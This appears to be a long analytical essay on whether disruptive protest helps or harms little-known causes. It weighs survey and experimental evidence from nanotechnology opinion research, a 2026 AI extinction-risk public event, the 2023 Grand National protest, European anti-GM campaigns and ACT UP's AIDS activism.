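The Patriot Act was already famous, so new technologies make a better comparison with little-known causes. Druckman and Bolsen (2011), in *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies*, ran experiments over time on genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, microscopic cylinders of carbon. Adding facts to an argument did little to make it more persuasive. Once people had a clear opinion, they interpreted new facts in its favour, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

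Motivated reasoning could explain how a first impression lasts after people forget what caused it. A reader who has forgotten the blockade but still thinks the cause is nonsense may doubt a sound study of chicken welfare. But motivated reasoning requires a clear opinion to defend, and a short report about lorries and arrests may not give readers a clear opinion about farming.

People seem to form opinions quickly. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a survey of about 1,800 Americans on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. About 80% had heard little or nothing about it, yet 90% gave an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Kahan and Rejeski attribute this to a rapid emotional reaction.

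That 90% may exaggerate how many people had an opinion. In the survey, described in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008), participants read a short neutral description of nanotechnology and then chose from four answers, none of them neutral. They were told to skip any question if they were unsure, but picking an answer took no more effort. Nobody asked them again a month later, so we don't know how many would have given the same answer.

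The survey also included an experiment, in which about 350 participants read two more paragraphs before answering. One listed possible benefits of nanotechnology, such as better treatments for disease, and the other listed possible dangers, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. The other 1,500 or so participants did not see these paragraphs. Earlier polls had found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more, which led some researchers to expect the public to like it more as people learned about it.

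The information divided people instead. Compared with similar people who had read nothing extra, those who valued individual freedom and were comfortable with social hierarchy were more likely to think nanotechnology's benefits outweighed its risks, while those who valued equality and community were more likely to think the opposite. Braman and colleagues concluded that people with certain values were more likely both to read about nanotechnology and to like it, and that familiarity hadn't caused the favourable views in the earlier polls. The early supporters of a little-known cause may also be a poor guide to how other people will respond.

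The experiment also suggests that better information may not be enough for moderates to correct a bad first impression. Participants all read the same balanced paragraphs, and their views still diverged. Their values may have mattered more than whatever they heard first. But a protest can affect which values people connect with an issue, partly through who appears to support it.

In a second experiment that Kahan and Rejeski describe, people read arguments about nanotechnology from fictional policy experts. They tended to agree with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever side that expert took. When experts who shared their values appeared on both sides, participants' views moved closer together. If a conservative farmer first sees a cause supported by young activists chained to a gate, the farmer may decide it isn't for people like them and never properly consider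 the argument. None of the nanotechnology experiments included protesters, though, so the farmer example is an extrapolation.

### A public talk on AI and extinction

A Harvard study tested how easily people change their minds about a more recent issue, existential risk from AI. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising objections and drawing out his argument, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

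Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

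People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this if people who know less have weaker opinions. But the groups are small. The 60% in the top row is nine people, and the 20% in the bottom row is two. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard an hour of new arguments might decide that they had known only "a little", which could create some of the pattern in the table.

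The audience was also unusual. People who attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more open to its argument than most. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. All but one of the 89 had heard something about the subject.

The setting could have produced some of the change too. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report a higher estimate after the talk, even in an anonymous survey. Braman and colleagues had compared separate groups instead of asking the same people twice, because people may change their answers to seem open-minded. Comparing separate groups would have been hard at a single public event.

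The Harvard study therefore shows that an hour of argument can move some interested newcomers, but Kestin and Soares report no later survey, so we don't know whether the change lasted. Newcomers who are easily persuaded can also be easily persuaded back, so one who went from 50% to 70% after hearing Soares might return to 50% after an equally good talk by a sceptic. However, confidence rose most among people who had known only a little, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and if that confidence lasted, they might resist the sceptic. If it merely reflected how recently they had heard a clear argument, the sceptic could make them just as confident of the opposite.

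The same applies to a bad impression of protesters, except that a short news report gives people much less to remember than an hour-long discussion does.

### When a bad impression is likely to last

Strong emotion probably makes people decide at once. A driver who misses a hospital appointment because of a blockade is likely to form a lasting opinion on the spot, while someone who skims the story over breakfast may not form one. People can also direct their emotion at the wrong thing. In another experiment that Kahan and Rejeski describe, emphasizing that nanotechnology could help against arsenic in drinking water or biological weapons made people think nanotechnology itself was riskier. They apparently transferred their fear of these dangers to the technology meant to counter them. A frightening report about a protest might similarly make people fear a new cause, though Kahan and Rejeski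 don't say whether the fear in the experiment lasted.

Hostility after a single protest can fade, as it seems to have done after activists disrupted the Grand National. But if activists have to keep protesting to stay in the news, and most of the coverage is about arrests, each new protest renews the bad impression along with the attention. The health care experiment suggests that people who hear the same early message several times become harder to persuade later.

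A bad impression can also last because nothing replaces it. Chong and Druckman found that the latest message usually has the most influence, but if someone reads one report about a blockade and never hears of the cause again, that report remains the latest message. When a pollster calls a year later, this person may know nothing else about the cause. The risk is greatest for the most obscure causes and smaller for AI, which people already know from films and constant news coverage.

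Group identity is probably the most durable influence, because it can work even after people forget the blockade. Once they associate a cause with a certain sort of person, they can judge each new argument by who is making it. The experiment with fictional experts suggests that a movement should find supporters with visibly different values and introduce them to the public early. For farmed animals, these might include a conservative politician or a farmer who has stopped keeping chickens indoors. A movement with a few dozen members may not know anyone like that.

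## Disruption for little-known causes: animal rights and genetically modified crops

In 2023, Social Change Lab surveyed 120 scholars of protest on whether disruption helps a cause like farmed animal advocacy, which few people know much about and few support. It reports that 48% thought disruption would be at least somewhat effective and 42% thought it would be at least somewhat ineffective, a difference of about seven people if all 120 answered.

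The scholars had clearer views on well-known causes. In Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 69% thought disruption effective for those of these causes with high support, such as climate change, while 30% thought so for those with low support, such as opposition to vaccination. The questionnaire defined "effective" as bringing about good outcomes overall, such as lower greenhouse gas emissions, so the scholars had to weigh any attention a protest won against any goodwill it lost.

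The written summaries give no percentage for causes with low awareness and high support, for which the questionnaire's example was traffic safety. But 22 scholars' individual answers appear beside their comments, and a count of those gives a rough idea:

| Awareness and support | Example | All respondents: effective | Of 22: effective | Of 22: ineffective | Of 22: no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
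| Low, low | Farmed animals | 48% | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Low, high | Traffic safety | – | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| High, low | Opposition to vaccination | 30% | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| High, high | Climate change | 69% | 16 | 3 | 3 |

Half of the subgroup of 22 respondents thought disruption would work for traffic safety. This subgroup was more favourable to disruption than the full group on each of the other three causes, so the figure for all respondents is probably below half.

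These are informed opinions, but they don't come from a random sample. Social Change Lab listed about 100 academics whose papers it rated highly or who edited leading journals. Just over half replied, and the group asked them to pass the survey on to two or three colleagues, so most of the 120 respondents probably came through referrals. Scholars who like disruptive movements may also be more likely to study them. At least one respondent, Ben Kenward, had taken part in Extinction Rebellion's blockades.

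The scholars' comments show why they disagreed. Michelle Beyeler of the University of Zurich rated disruption highly effective for farmed animals and highly ineffective for climate change, because it raises awareness but can reduce a cause's existing support. Davis, the psychologist who studied hostile press coverage of protesters, thought disruption could help on climate change because people who dislike the protest can still discuss a cause they agree with. Davis saw no benefit in getting people to discuss a cause they already know and reject. Davis expected no effect for farmed animals, because most people resist engaging with the realities of factory farming.

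Beyeler's answer makes sense if people haven't heard about farmed animals, while Davis's makes sense if they would rather not hear about them. A protest at a horse race that April gave researchers a chance to study the public's reaction.

### The 2023 Grand National

The Grand National is Britain's biggest horse race, run each April at Aintree in Liverpool. On 15 April 2023 Animal Rising, a group that opposes using animals for food and entertainment, tried to stop it. The BBC's *Grand National 2023* (2023) reports that nine people got onto the course, the race started 14 minutes late and police arrested 118 people. A spokesperson said the group wanted to save a horse's life and start a conversation about people's "broken relationship" with animals. Hill Sixteen, one of three horses to die at the three-day meeting, died after falling at the first fence. Its trainer blamed the protesters, saying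 the delay had unsettled everyone.

Rogers, Özden and colleagues at Social Change Lab found that more than 400 articles mentioned Animal Rising on a single day. Broadcasters and other outlets invited its spokespeople to more than 60 interviews.

The race was already controversial. *Used like Pawns or Treated like Kings?*, a commentary on racehorse welfare, reports an average of 0.75 horse deaths a year since 1950 and describes growing public unease. A YouGov poll covered in The Independent's *Public opinion split on horse racing as Polanski calls for ban* (2026) found that 38% wanted to ban horse racing, 38% wanted it to continue and 24% were undecided. Animal Rising's wider argument, that racing and farming are part of the same wrong, was probably much less familiar. Like Just Stop Oil with its licences, the group used a famous subject to draw attention to a more obscure one.

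Social Change Lab surveyed 1,997 people before the race and 1,720 just after it, according to Faunalytics' *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. Some questions measured attitudes that Animal Rising had said it wanted to change. The researchers then checked whether people who had heard more about the group or the protest had changed their views more between the surveys.

The more people had heard, the more they said they had thought about animal welfare in the past week. But they also agreed less that society has a broken relationship with animals or should change how it treats animals used for entertainment or food, and they thought worse of vegans. Those who had heard more about the protest became more accepting of using animals for entertainment, but awareness of the group itself was not linked to this change.

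As in the Extinction Rebellion survey, other news could have affected people's answers. Anyone who heard a lot about the protest probably also heard about the dead horse and the trainer's accusation, so some of the hostility may have been a reaction to those rather than to the 14-minute delay.

The protest also seems to have divided people. Attitudes worsened among those whose views on animal issues were already fairly unfavourable, and improved among a much smaller group whose views were very favourable. Social Change Lab's *Animal Rising's Grand National Protest* calls this analysis exploratory, so another study would need to confirm the pattern.

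An experiment gives better evidence that protests like this one can do harm, at least briefly. In Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, 4,757 people read about activists disrupting a horse race, openly taking sheep from a farm or blocking a KFC drive-through. In different versions, the activists appealed to people's love of animals, described the harm that using animals causes, or proposed a switch to plant-based food.

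*Better for Animals*, an evidence review by Animal Charity Evaluators, reports that most combinations worsened people's attitudes and reduced their support for pro-animal policies and their willingness to act. The KFC blockade did the most harm and the horse race disruption the least. The researchers had chosen people with above-average concern for animals, so they expected the general public to react even more negatively.

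Animal Rising gained recruits and money anyway. Sign-ups rose when a journalist leaked the plan some days before the race and peaked again just before it, so the group was attracting people before it disrupted anything. In the days after the protest, donations reached their highest level of the year so far, apart from one day in February. Research on Animal Rising and Just Stop Oil, summarized by Faunalytics, found an average of 58 more donations in weeks with protests. That increase would be very small for a large charity, but it could matter to a new group.

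### Six months later

Social Change Lab surveyed 1,356 people six months after the race and found that the link between hearing about the protest and thinking worse of the cause had disappeared. Ostarek, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*, take this to mean that disruption causes an emotional reaction that fades. Chong and Druckman's experiments on political messages suggest that the reaction would fade for most people.

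By October 2023, however, people were thinking about animal welfare no more often than before the race, according to Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. The surveys could therefore detect neither the harm nor the gain in attention. Any remaining benefits of the protest came mostly from the new donors and activists, if they stayed.

It is also possible that the hostility didn't fade and the survey failed to pick it up. Some people may have forgotten the protest but kept the bad opinion it gave them. Suppose that 60 people in 100 hear about a protest and their support for the cause falls by 10 points, while the other 40 don't change. Six months later, half of the 60 have forgotten the protest and tell the pollster they never heard of it, though their support hasn't recovered. The group that reports not having heard now has 70 people in it, and its average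 change is

(40 × 0 + 30 × (−10)) / 70 ≈ −4.3 points

The gap between the two groups has shrunk from 10 points to 5.7, although the protest has done just as much harm as before. Researchers can avoid this problem by using what people said about the protest at the time. Even if they don't, forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If nearly all of the 60 forgot, the gap in this example would still be about 4 points, though a survey might well miss it because so few people would still remember the protest.

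Another possibility is that the angriest people stopped answering. The Ecologist's *The impact of protest* describes the main survey as longitudinal, meaning it followed the same people over time. The fall from 1,997 respondents to 1,356 suggests that about a third dropped out. If people who were furious about the race were less willing to answer more questions about animals, their dropping out could explain why the link disappeared. The smaller sample itself matters less, because going from 1,720 people to 1,356 widens the margin of error by only about 13%.

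Fading still seems the most likely explanation, because it fits the earlier experiments and doesn't require an unusual pattern of forgetting or dropping out. But this was one protest, and its critics worry mainly about repeated ones. Social Change Lab itself warns that the harm from less persuasive tactics might build up when protests are frequent.

The researchers also questioned a separate group of 1,441 people, whose attitudes to animals were more favourable than those of the people surveyed before the race. Social Change Lab's *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest* suggests that the anger may have worn off while people absorbed the idea that humans' relationship with animals is unacceptable, but acknowledges that something unrelated to the protest could have caused the improvement.

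That caution is justified, because attitudes improved whether or not people knew about the protest. If the idea had spread by conversation to people who never heard where it came from, we would expect them to be thinking about animals more than before, but people in the main survey weren't. Ostarek and colleagues go further and suggest that the early backlash "might be a necessary short-term setback", but the surveys don't show that attitudes would have improved any less without it.

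The race's organizers introduced several rules the following year to protect the horses, according to Animal Charity Evaluators. The protest may have contributed, since The Conversation credits it with prompting the RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, to call for a review of the three deaths. But the deaths were a good reason for a review anyway, and the organizers had already redesigned parts of the course after a safety review in 2012. Even Hill Sixteen's trainer, who was angry with the protesters, said that a shorter run to the first fence and a smaller field were obvious things to consider. Safer racing also falls far short of Animal Rising's goal, which was for people to stop using animals for entertainment and food.

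### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European activists against genetically modified (GM) crops got much closer to their goal. Scientists produced the first GM plant in the early 1980s, but most Europeans didn't know what the technology was in the mid-1980s. Green parties and environmental groups questioned its safety for years without much effect. Then, between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

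The protests against GM crops were mostly small. Activists dressed as superheroes took over offices of Monsanto, the American seed company. Others took their clothes off at the World Food Summit or destroyed crops in the fields. They got a lot of coverage, apparently without ever holding a march of tens of thousands. Newspapers wrote more about GM food as the decade went on and increasingly stressed its risks over its benefits. The tone of the coverage probably affected opinion more than the amount.

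Supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their products in March 1998, and the major chains had done so by the following spring. Several governments banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 five of them refused to accept any new GM crops, which halted approvals for years. The industry had plenty of money to fight back. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. Two decades later, EU farmers were growing only about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

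Small, disruptive protests appear to have worked for this obscure subject, but the activists were also lucky in their timing. In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people who ate infected beef. GM crops began arriving in Europe the same year, and in February 1997 scientists presented Dolly, a cloned sheep. Neither the disease nor the sheep had any logical connection to GM crops, but people who had just learned that officials were wrong about beef had reason to distrust them about other food. Political scientists call such sudden, visible events "focusing events".

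Campaigners stepped up their protests in the same years as the food scares, so we can't neatly separate the effects of the two. Opposition rose in nearly every EU country, in most by ten points or more. A rise that broad suggests causes that crossed borders, such as the beef scare, but television also carried pictures of activists in costume across borders. A third of people in Britain and nearly half in France were already against GM food in 1996, before much of the disruption.

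Kevin Gillan, who studies social movements at the University of Manchester, said in the expert survey that he thinks direct action contributed to the European moratorium but probably wouldn't have been enough alone. In Gillan's view, it didn't have to work mainly through public opinion, because EU decisions were somewhat insulated from it. Activists who destroyed crops showed farmers and scientists the opposition up close, while others fought over technical and legal questions at the European level.

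If that is right, the moratorium is weaker evidence that disruption wins over the public than it first appears. But the supermarkets' behaviour suggests that public opinion did matter, since shops care about what their customers will buy. Shoppers may have put pressure on the supermarkets while crop-trashing did the same to growers.

The movement had other advantages that most obscure causes lack. Consumer groups, religious groups and farmers joined the environmentalists, and several national governments included Green parties. Each government could also restrict GM crops without waiting for the rest of Europe. The same stunts and coverage might have achieved far less in a country where a single unsympathetic ministry made the decision.

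### Why low support may matter more than low awareness

The animal rights and anti-GM movements both won wide coverage with few protesters, and both protested around the time of shocking news about animals or food. Hearing about Animal Rising initially made people less sympathetic to its cause, while Europeans turned against GM crops as the protests grew.

Low awareness doesn't explain the difference well, because the protests about the less familiar subject did better. British people in 2023 knew far more about horse racing than most Europeans in 1996 knew about gene splicing.

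What the activists asked of people may explain more. Opponents of GM food wanted shoppers to refuse a product that offered them little beyond a slightly lower price. The public was much more supportive of similar techniques when they had obvious benefits, as in medicine. Animal Rising, by contrast, wanted people to rethink what they eat. In Social Change Lab's experiment, the protest that interfered with people buying chicken did more harm than the one disrupting a horse race. The message proposing plant-based food was also among the less persuasive.

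Animal Charity Evaluators describes an experiment in Britain and Australia with similar results. People who read about a vegan protest thought worse of vegans and defended eating meat more strongly than people who read about a comparison protest. It made no difference whether the vegan protest was disruptive, so readers seem to have objected more to the demand than to the tactic.

The expert survey supports this only in part. For well-known causes, the share of scholars who thought disruption effective was 39 percentage points lower when public support was low. But among the 22 whose answers we can compare, support made almost no difference for little-known causes. Twelve thought disruption would work for farmed animals and 11 for traffic safety. Traffic safety may have been a poor example of a little-known cause with high support. Pamela Oliver of the University of Wisconsin, one of the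 22, had trouble imagining any such issue. Oliver's best guess was one where people might know they want something without knowing that a particular policy affects it.

That guess fits GM crops rather well. Europeans already wanted safe food and could easily see GM crops as a threat to it, so people who had never heard of GM soya could oppose it as soon as campaigners told them about it. Farmed animals are a harder case because many people who care about animals also eat them. If Davis is right that these people avoid thinking about factory farms, a protest that forces the subject on them will meet resistance from the start.

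So how people react when they first hear of an unknown cause may matter more than how many have heard of it. Two cases can't prove this, because mad cow disease, Green ministers and the EU's rules could explain the GM campaigners' success on their own. But before starting a disruptive protest, a movement can get some idea of the likely reaction by describing its demand to people who have never heard of it and asking what they think. The answers would need careful handling, since people readily give opinions on things they know little about, as they did on nanotechnology. It would help to ask the same people again a few weeks later, and to find out what they would be willing to give up.

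## ACT UP and AIDS: disruption for a stigmatized cause

AIDS activists in the United States already had the public's attention when they turned to disruption, but many Americans blamed the people they spoke for. Americans knew about AIDS well before the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) formed in New York in March 1987. The group is therefore not an example of disruption working for a little-known cause, although people often credit it with making an ignored disease visible.

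### What Americans knew by March 1987

Singer, Rogers and Corcoran (1987), in *A Report*, collected 22 early surveys about AIDS. The share of people who had heard of the disease rose from 77% in June 1983 to 99% in August 1986. Only about 6% knew someone who had it, so most people probably learned of it from the news. Sizeable minorities still wrongly thought they could catch it by sharing a drinking glass.

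In October 1986, 55% of poll respondents named AIDS among the country's two or three most serious medical problems, second only to cancer. It ranked lower when compared with problems of all kinds. In a December 1985 *Los Angeles Times* poll that let people choose up to two problems from a list, 8% chose AIDS and 26% chose crime. In November 1986, 19% of respondents were very worried that they or someone they knew would get AIDS.

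To find out what put AIDS in the news, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, counted 6,694 stories about the disease in three major newspapers and on the three television networks' evening news between June 1981 and December 1988. The six outlets ran only 59 of these stories in the first 23 months. Coverage first jumped in May 1983, after a medical journal editorial wrongly suggested that ordinary household contact might spread the disease.

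The biggest jump in AIDS coverage came in July 1985, when the average went from 14 stories a month to 143. The film star Rock Hudson disclosed that month that he had AIDS, and in August a dispute broke out over whether Ryan White, a 13-year-old in Indiana who had the disease, could attend school. The discovery of the virus in 1984 had caused no such jump. White got 117 stories and Hudson 74, together only about 3% of all the stories in the study. Rogers and colleagues think the two cases mattered mainly because they changed how journalists saw AIDS, which they had previously treated as a story about science and gay men.

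In February 1987, a month before ACT UP formed, coverage rose again by about half after a federal health official recommended widespread testing for the virus. Using a statistical test, the researchers detected changes in the level of coverage in May 1983, July 1985 and February 1987, but not at the nine other dates they tried.

This is good evidence that ACT UP didn't put AIDS on the news agenda, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The higher coverage lasted through the group's first 21 months, and its protests may have helped sustain it. The data also end too early to cover two of ACT UP's largest protests. From 1983 onward, about 30% of stories concerned government policy, so ACT UP doesn't seem to have shifted coverage toward policy in general. But that category is too broad to show whether journalists wrote more about the approval of new drugs, which the group most wanted to change.

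### Neglect and stigma

Officials had responded to AIDS much more slowly than the public had learned about it. Gallup's *Fear and Anxiety During the 1980s AIDS Crisis* recounts a 1982 exchange in which a reporter asked whether President Reagan was tracking the epidemic. Reagan's press secretary answered, "I don't have it, do you?" and the other reporters laughed. Reagan gave no public speech about AIDS until May 1987, by which time doctors had reported more than 35,000 cases.

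Many Americans also blamed the patients. In Gallup's 1987 polls, 51% agreed that people who got AIDS were at fault, and more than 40% thought the disease might be God's punishment for immoral sexual behaviour. A third would have let employers fire people who had it, and 21% wanted to isolate them from society. Yet 78% said people with AIDS deserved compassion, so blame and sympathy often went together.

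ACT UP faced official neglect and a stigma against gay men and drug users, but the public already knew about the disease. Most Americans had formed their first impression of AIDS years earlier, from news about a frightening illness among people they often disapproved of. The case therefore doesn't show whether disruption spoils the public's first impression of an unknown cause.

Few people knew how the government tested and approved drugs. In that respect, ACT UP's task resembled Just Stop Oil's with the North Sea licences.

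### Four protests

On 24 March 1987, more than 250 people blocked rush-hour traffic on Wall Street. The protest earned ACT UP its first national headlines, according to the University of Washington. The protesters objected to the high price of AZT, the first effective AIDS drug, and to slow drug approvals by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They also demanded public education and protection against discrimination. They hung an effigy of the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, on a nearby church, and police arrested 17 people.

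NYC LGBT Historic Sites Project's *ACT UP Demonstration at the New York Stock Exchange* reports that soon after protesters blocked Wall Street, the FDA announced it would cut two years from an approval process that could take nine. But in the same month as the protest, the agency announced a plan to give some dying patients access to unapproved drugs, so it had probably been working on faster access before the protest.

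ACT UP returned to Wall Street a year later. One driver stuck in the traffic told WABC, a New York television station, that there were "a lot of other people with more serious problems than me". The station found other sympathetic bystanders too, though a few interviews aren't enough to show what most drivers thought.

The protest at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland on 11 October 1988 was larger and more focused. According to *1000 Challenge FDA; 176 Arrested* (1988), more than 1,000 activists took part in small groups, each with a scene planned for the cameras, and police arrested 176 of them. Some lay down under cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo. R.I.P." A placebo is an inactive treatment that researchers give to some patients for comparison.

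ACT UP wanted the FDA to approve drugs sooner once tests had shown them to be safe and theoretically effective. It also wanted insurance cover for experimental treatments, a wider range of patients in trials and an end to placebo trials. It insisted that it was "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy", according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025).

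At least some of the coverage conveyed this. The Los Angeles Times' *Police Arrest AIDS Protesters Blocking Access to FDA Offices* began "Protesters demanding faster access to AIDS treatments". ACT UP's message was easier to convey than Just Stop Oil's because ACT UP blocked the offices of the agency it wanted to change. A single photograph of a tombstone about placebos was also enough to explain the complaint.

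Within days, the FDA announced faster procedures for approving drugs. However, the Los Angeles Times article *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs* traces the changes to a request from a task force on regulation chaired by Vice President George Bush, who was running for president that autumn. Activists suspected the timing was political and doubted that the agency had enough staff to carry out the changes.

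ACT UP's most notorious protest was against the Catholic Church. On 10 December 1989, thousands of people protested outside St Patrick's Cathedral in New York against Cardinal John O'Connor's positions on safe-sex education, homosexuality and abortion. Some went inside during mass and shouted, lay in the aisles or chained themselves to pews. One of them, a former altar boy named Tom Keane, crumbled a communion wafer. Police arrested 111 people, 43 of them inside, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

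Most of the criticism was about the wafer. Time's *In A Rage over AIDS* called the scene "sacrilegious". A *New York Times* editorial deplored an "act of desecration", and Mayor Ed Koch, who was at the mass, complained of "fascist tactics", according to Catholic League's *Covering Up for ACT UP*, a hostile account. Gay in the 80s' *1989 ACT UP Disrupt Mass at St Patrick's Cathedral New York* (2019) notes that some of ACT UP's own members also condemned Keane's action. But ACT UP Oral History Project's *Stop the Church* says the protest first brought the group worldwide attention. The Church kept its teaching on condoms, and we can't trace any change in policy to the protest.

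On 21 May 1990, about 1,000 activists protested at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the government's drug trials, and occupied an official's office. Police arrested 82. One chant was "Ten years, one billion dollars, one drug, big deal". The activists wanted researchers to test more drugs, including treatments for the infections that killed many patients, and to give patients a say in which trials went ahead.

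John James, who edited a newsletter about AIDS treatments, thought the public wouldn't follow this dispute. People could easily picture the FDA keeping medicine from the dying, but they couldn't judge whether scientists were testing the right compounds. Yet this protest was part of the campaign that produced ACT UP's clearest institutional gain. Patients' representatives won regular seats on the committees that ran the trials, and officials opened all the committees' meetings to them.

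### How activists got into the room

Activists had been studying for this since before the FDA protest, when ACT UP gave its members a 35-page handbook on how the agency worked. Mark Harrington, who helped write it, had studied German critical theory and worked as a scriptwriter. He stayed up one night listing the scientific words he needed to learn, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members.

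In June 1989 ACT UP took a detailed critique of the government's trials to an AIDS conference in Montreal. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for those trials, later recalled being almost afraid to approach the men handing it out. She disagreed with much of the critique but found parts of it sensible, and she soon invited activists to discuss trial design with government statisticians.

Researchers had a practical reason to listen to activists. A trial fails if too few patients sign up, and its results become hard to interpret if patients break the rules. Activists warned that patients were secretly taking other drugs, or sharing their pills in case some were placebos. It is unclear how common this was, since blood tests in one large trial found little drug sharing. But recruitment was clearly difficult. Jim Eigo of ACT UP described a New York site where researchers screened 150 people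 for a trial and found only three eligible, because the rules excluded patients taking various other medicines.

Eigo and others proposed that patients who couldn't join a trial should get the drug anyway while the trial continued. Researchers had worried that nobody would then volunteer for the trial. The activists replied that people who had another way to get the drug would join only if they were willing to follow the rules, so the results would be more reliable. They persuaded Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, and in June 1989 he publicly backed the plan, known as parallel track.

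The activists changed their minds too. They had called placebo trials unethical, but after working with the statisticians, Eigo accepted that a short placebo trial was sometimes the quickest way to answer an important question.

Activists took longer to get onto the NIH committees overseeing AIDS drugs. When they walked uninvited into a meeting in late 1989, officials offered them a separate advisory group. The activists held out for committee seats, and Fauci eventually agreed over the objections of many researchers. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, describes activists as full voting members of these committees and as representatives at the FDA's advisory meetings.

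Protest and negotiation often involved the same people. The activist Peter Staley suggested having dinner with Fauci to warn him about the NIH protest. ACT UP could therefore gain from its own disruption even if officials did not turn to a separate moderate group.

This arrangement strained the movement. According to a Schneps Media review of a history of ACT UP, the group voted to stop its women members from protesting at a session of the 1990 international AIDS conference because its negotiators wanted to keep talking to researchers. The women objected that the research excluded women. Drug users were similarly excluded. Fauci told one activist, himself a recovered addict, that drug users were "a noncompliant population" who wouldn't stick to a trial's rules.

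Influence over drug approval didn't always help patients. In Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 20*, an activist recalls voting in 1992 to approve the drug ddC because patients were desperate, not because it looked effective. The drug had serious side effects and turned out to have no benefit.

### Would the reforms have happened anyway?

POZ's *All in Good Time* lists ACT UP's protests alongside later concessions. For example, activists protested in June 1988 against the price of a drug that prevents a deadly pneumonia, and the manufacturer cut the price later that year. The list can't show that the protests caused the concessions, and several of the larger reforms have strong rival explanations.

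Conservatives had been trying for years to loosen the FDA's control over new medicines, and the Bush task force shared that aim. Patients were also importing unapproved drugs through "buyers clubs", which the agency found hard to police. In July 1988, three months before the protest at its headquarters, the FDA agreed to let people import small amounts of these drugs for their own use. Congress had roughly doubled AIDS spending each year since 1983, a trend that began well before ACT UP.

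These pressures could explain much of the FDA's change of course. They don't explain as well why patients gained seats on NIH research committees, because companies and conservatives who wanted faster approval had no obvious reason to ask for that. The government's statisticians had wanted more flexible trials for years but hadn't persuaded the researchers. ACT UP's influence is therefore easier to see at the NIH than at the FDA, even though the public understood the NIH dispute less.

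The effect of the protests is hard to separate from the effect of the activists' knowledge. David Barr, a lawyer in ACT UP, said that a meeting with the FDA two weeks after the 1988 protest was "very different", both because the group had shown its strength on the street and because its negotiators understood the issues. Fauci said in 1989 that officials had come to see much of the activists' criticism as "absolutely valid". These accounts suggest that disruption helped activists get a hearing, where their knowledge helped them persuade officials. But both men had taken part in the events, and no comparable group of AIDS activists studied the science without protesting.

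### Public opinion during the protests

The polls show little sign that ACT UP made AIDS more salient to the public. The first three figures below come from Rogers and colleagues, and the rest come from Gallup, which asked people to name the country's most urgent health problem.

| Date of poll | Named AIDS as the top health problem |
|---|---|
| Late 1985 | 31% |
| Late 1986 | 33% |
| April 1987 | 70% |
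| October 1987 | 68% |
| May 1991 | 45% |
| November 1991 | 55% |
| March 1992 | 41% |
| October 1997 | 29% |

The share doubled between late 1986 and April 1987, when ACT UP was a few weeks old and the debate over testing was getting heavy news coverage. It then fell between October 1987 and May 1991, which included the last three of the protests described above. It might have fallen further without them, and Americans were growing more worried about the cost of health care. The rise in November 1991 came a week after the basketball star Magic Johnson announced that he had HIV, which again suggests that a famous patient affected the public more than a protest did.

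Stigma declined as well. Gallup found that support for isolating people with AIDS fell from 21% in 1987 to 7% in 1997. ACT UP may have contributed, but by 1997 Americans had also had ten more years to learn how the virus spreads, and doctors had much better drugs. These polls covered AIDS and the people who had it, not ACT UP, so they can't isolate the protests' effect on salience or stigma.

### What officials needed from the protesters

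The outrage over St Patrick's didn't stop the NIH from giving activists seats on its committees, which is evidence that officials don't always avoid people with a bad reputation. But Fauci's researchers already worked on AIDS, and they couldn't drop the subject just because some activists had offended Catholics. A scientist deciding whether to take up an obscure cause can choose another topic.

The activists also represented patients whom researchers needed as volunteers, and they could use newspapers and organizations that gay communities had built before the epidemic. Campaigners for farmed animals could learn the relevant science just as thoroughly, but farmers and regulators do not need their cooperation.

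## Is AI risk an unfamiliar issue?

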